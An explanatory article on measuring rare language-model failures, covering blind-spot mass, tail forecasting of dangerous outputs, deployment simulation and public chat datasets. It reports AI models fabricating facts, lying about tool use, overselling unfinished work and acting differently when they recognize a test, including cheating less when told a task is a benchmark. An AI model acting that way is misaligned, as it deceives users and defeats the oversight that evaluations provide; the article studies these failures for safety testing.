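A type of conversation can appear in the tests and still be poorly tested. If a model gives false answers to 5% of questions about drug interactions, a single test of that topic will pass 95% of the time. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 60 passes with no failures to be confident that the model's failure rate on the topic was below 5%.

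Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a paper from April 2026, extend the missing mass to cover such cases. They divide the situations in which a system operates into states. If $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in a sample of size $n$, the blind-spot mass is

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf 1\{N_n(x)<\tau\},$$

where the last factor is 1 for states seen fewer than $\tau$ times and 0 for the rest. When $\tau=1$, this is the missing mass. For the topic of drug interactions, a tester might choose $\tau=60$.

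Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-B_n)\,A_{\text{supported}}+B_n\,A_{\text{blind}}.$$

Suppose a model is 99% accurate on well-tested topics, and poorly tested topics make up the other 10% of use. Correct answers on well-tested topics then make up 89.1% of all answers, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.1%, depending on how accurate the model is on the poorly tested topics.

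Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions, not on language models. In one sensor dataset, they first defined states by activity (14 states), then added sensor tilt (44 states), and then movement intensity (78 states). Blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data stayed the same. Splitting failures into narrower types also raises the Good-Turing estimate.

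Their main result is that states seen fewer than five times held about 95% of the probability, both in the hospital data and in the sensor data when divided even more finely. They conclude that the problem is general, but the similarity may well be a coincidence of how they defined the states. The hospital sample had only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so it is unsurprising that all but about 14 of them (95%) had a code that appeared fewer than five times.

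The published figures also don't use the Good-Turing method. Pal and colleagues estimated each state's probability as its share of the sample, which gives a state that never appeared a probability of zero. With $\tau=1$, their calculation would therefore never show any blind spots. Requiring a minimum number of tests per topic is still useful if the tester separately estimates the total probability of unseen states.

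### Forecasting rare behaviour

The methods above count failures, so they need a sample large enough to contain some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that each prompt produces a particular bad output. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 runs and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first has a higher failure probability. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities on a small set of prompts and extrapolate from the highest ones to a much larger set.

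Let $p$ be a prompt's failure probability. The method first converts it to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the method assumes that for large $n$

$$\ln\frac1n=a\,\psi(n)+b.$$

The tester fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extends it to larger $n$. Solving for the score and converting back gives the forecast:

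$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

The paper prints the solution with the wrong sign on $b$. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose the highest failure probability is about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 100,000 among 1,000. In base 10, $-\log p$ falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Multiplying by 5/6 twice more gives 4.17 and 3.47, so the forecast is about 7 in 100,000 among 10,000 prompts and 3 in 10,000 among 100,000.

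The main experiments concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training, all of which much newer models have since replaced. In most of the experiments, "failure" meant producing one specific sentence, because its probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling.

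When the large set was 100 times the size of the small one (90,000 prompts against 900), 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the highest probability, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must often have been far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make the model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

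Low probabilities can add up even if no single prompt is especially risky. If a model answers each of $n$ prompts once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 prompts. When they forecast from a small set of 1,000 prompts, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for a simpler method.

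All of these forecasts depend on the shape of the tail, meaning the few prompts with the highest scores. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. The straight line follows from one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, which supports the choice but does not prove it. They also warn that a small set of prompts may not reach far enough into the tail, and that a fit to only ten prompts is sensitive to chance.

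The forecasts also assume that the small and large sets come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none of these, and no line fitted to the other prompts will predict the failures they cause. The experiments extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many prompts, while a popular chatbot receives far more than 90,000.

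A tester could use the method to estimate how often a model will eventually produce false or toxic outputs, but would have to name the behaviour in advance, whereas the Good-Turing estimate includes kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Most false and toxic outputs can take many forms, so the tester would also need to sample repeatedly. In a smaller experiment of this kind, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 500 when too few prompts had produced any failures. They correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in about three-quarters of cases.

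Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts would produce 100,000 answers to judge. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, a prompt that never failed would appear to fail 1% of the time, and the ten highest scores might reflect the judge's mistakes more than the model's.

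## Testing on realistic user conversations

Estimating how a model will fail after release requires a sample of real traffic, but an unreleased model has no users. A developer that has already released an earlier model can reuse that model's conversations. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

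### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest. The part that remains is called the prefix.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
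4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that a judge model will use to detect each kind, and count how often each one occurs.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a hotel's price, then complained that the answer was wrong and told the model to check again. The simulation keeps both user messages and GPT-5.2's first answer, and GPT-5.4 writes the second answer. If GPT-5.4 claims to have rechecked the price when it hasn't, the judge records a failure.

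If the judge finds $K$ failures of one kind in $N$ replies, the forecast for that kind is

$$\hat r=\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}.$$

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the simulation produces no failures.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the last three of these releases. Newer models have since replaced all four.

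### Sample size and detection

Williams and colleagues argue that the method largely reduces coverage to simulating enough conversations and detecting the failures in them. Users have already supplied the prompts, so testers don't have to think of every kind of prompt in advance, as the designer of a category grid must.

Sample size limits how rare a misbehaviour an audit can reliably catch. For their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that they would notice any that appeared at least ten times. With 95% confidence, the audit should catch every new kind with a rate above about 2.9 in 100,000. A kind just below that rate would still occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million conversations.

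Little evidence supports the detection assumption. The only new misbehaviour the researchers know of in these releases is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release, but this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit was also limited to new forms of misalignment, so it could have missed a new kind of toxic output.

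Even a large sample and a perfect audit aren't enough if the simulation fails to provoke the behaviour. GPT-5.4 showed calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, compared with 35.2 after release, a rate 21 times as high. Had the behaviour been new in GPT-5.4, 200,000 simulated conversations would have contained about three examples, rather than the 70 or so expected at the post-release rate, and an audit could easily have missed them.

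### What the categories measure

Nine of the 20 categories bear on false claims, deception or toxicity. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
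| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The "fabricated facts" category includes a false statement only if the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that the statement is false. None of the 20 categories covers honest mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary factual hallucination. The same method could measure it with a suitable oracle.

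The forecast correctly showed the rate of lying about tools roughly tripling. For fabricated facts, the forecast was about half of GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the rate then rose by a fifth. The simulation also underestimated harassment by a factor of about 1.7 and hate by a factor of about 1.6.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, the correlation can stay high even when a forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases in 100,000 when the true number was 10.

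Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases (12 of 13), while the Challenging Prompts did so in 54% (7 of 13). The comparison includes only disallowed content, because the Challenging Prompts don't test for deception. Over all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

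Three of the six wrong forecasts from the hard prompts were about extremism. No model failed on the hard prompts in that category, so they could not predict a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10. The simulation was also right all three times about extremism, but its failure rates there were so low that each forecast apparently rested on a few cases at most.

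A simpler baseline, which assumes that each category will keep the rate it had with the previous model, was harder to beat. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but it was no better overall on the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance ($p=0.66$). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This is a point in its favour because developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

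The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The published comparisons use the second set. The pre-release set was not significantly better than the hard prompts ($p=0.13$). The second set was significantly better ($p=0.006$), but correcting an error in the hard-prompt estimates weakened the result to $p=0.047$.

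To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, so that any difference from the actual rates came from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably better.

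### Models that recognize tests

A test predicts a model's behaviour after release only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that produced no insults whenever it detected a test could pass any toxicity suite, however high the suite's coverage.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from every group of traditional tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. "Metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone is overseeing it, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and up to 76% of records from the traditional tests. Those tests concerned coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour, so the figures may not apply to tests for hallucination or toxicity.

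Other companies' models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to separate 413 test records from 333 real conversations. The probability that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

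In one of their experiments, conversations written by some models looked more like tests than those written by others, even after another model had rewritten up to the last nine messages. A simulation replaces only one reply, so the earlier messages keep the old model's style. This seems to do little harm when both models come from OpenAI, but it might matter more when they come from different companies.

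Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models working as agents all did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that added one line to a task offering a chance to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that models always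 behave worse in real use than in tests.

### What past conversations leave out

Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only because the new model exists. If it has an added tool or is good enough to draft legal contracts, users will bring new tasks, and the simulation will have few prefixes that involve them. News events and school terms also change what people ask. Rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

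The study also misses some current use. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent to the models through other companies' software. People may well choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and summarizing an attached report is a well-known setting for hallucination.

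The new model writes only one reply in each simulation. Even when the prefix is long, the old model wrote the earlier replies, so a problem that the new model would build up gradually may never develop. The forecast for emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user to depend on it, was 10.6 per 100,000, about a third of the actual rate of 32.1. One category isn't enough to establish that simulating a single reply caused the underestimate, and simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The simulation also leaves out the user's next message, which can be a useful clue in an audit. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown failures from the way users respond.

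Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A judge asked to tell a real record from a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the second model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

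Rare and severe failures remain the most serious gap. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A severe failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Tail forecasts can estimate the rates of somewhat rarer failures if the tester already knows which behaviour to look for.

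A company releasing its first chatbot has no past conversations to replay. It could run a limited trial to collect some, or use conversations people had with someone else's model.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Researchers outside the large companies have the same problem. The best-known public substitute is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats.

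Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with actual ChatGPT rates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but not good enough to choose reliably between two models that perform similarly.

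Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65. The results were worst for six agent-related categories, including fabricated facts, concealing uncertainty and lying about tools, so public data is least predictive for most of the categories that involve false claims. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all misalignment categories, but the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure.

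The conversations probably explain much of this. About two thirds have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outside testers also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the judge needs to detect some kinds of deception. Hiding it raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

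Public records of coding agents now exist too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for severe cases of "overselling", such as declaring unfinished work complete, in existing agents rather than an unreleased model. They occurred in 1.8% of sessions from the public SWE-chat collection but only 0.1% of sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce. The users, tasks and models all differed, so an outside tester could get a rate many times higher with one collection than with the other.

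### Typical and difficult prompts

Testers can use a random sample of conversations to estimate how often users will meet a failure, and a set of difficult prompts to find out whether the failure is possible at all. Suppose a model writes threats in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations and in 10% of conversations designed to provoke them. A tester would almost certainly see no threats in 1,000 randomly sampled conversations, but about 100 in 1,000 of the difficult ones. The difficult set gives the developer plenty of examples to study, but the developer can't use its 10% failure rate to estimate how many users will receive a threat.

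Failure rates on OpenAI's hard prompts can be a poor forecast of failure rates in real conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on hard prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real conversations only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Because the hard prompts came from earlier models' failures, a new model can learn to handle those cases and still fail on others. Typical prompts aren't always a better guide, though. For sexual content in the same release, results on the hard prompts correctly predicted an increase, while the simulation predicted a decrease.

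Overall rankings may depend less on this choice. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). They suggest that both methods may mostly reflect a model's general quality. If so, a good overall rank on either test is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

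Testers can combine the two approaches by sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then weighting the results. If a share $w_s$ of all conversations belongs to group $s$, and the model fails in a share $p_s$ of that group, the overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_s w_s\,p_s.$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns drug doses. If a tester runs 10,000 of these and finds 20 dangerous false answers, the failure rate for the group is 0.2%, which adds two failures per million conversations to the overall rate. Finding the same 20 failures by random sampling would take about ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for future versions of their method. Testers would still need real traffic to supply the weights, and someone would have to guess correctly which conversations are risky.
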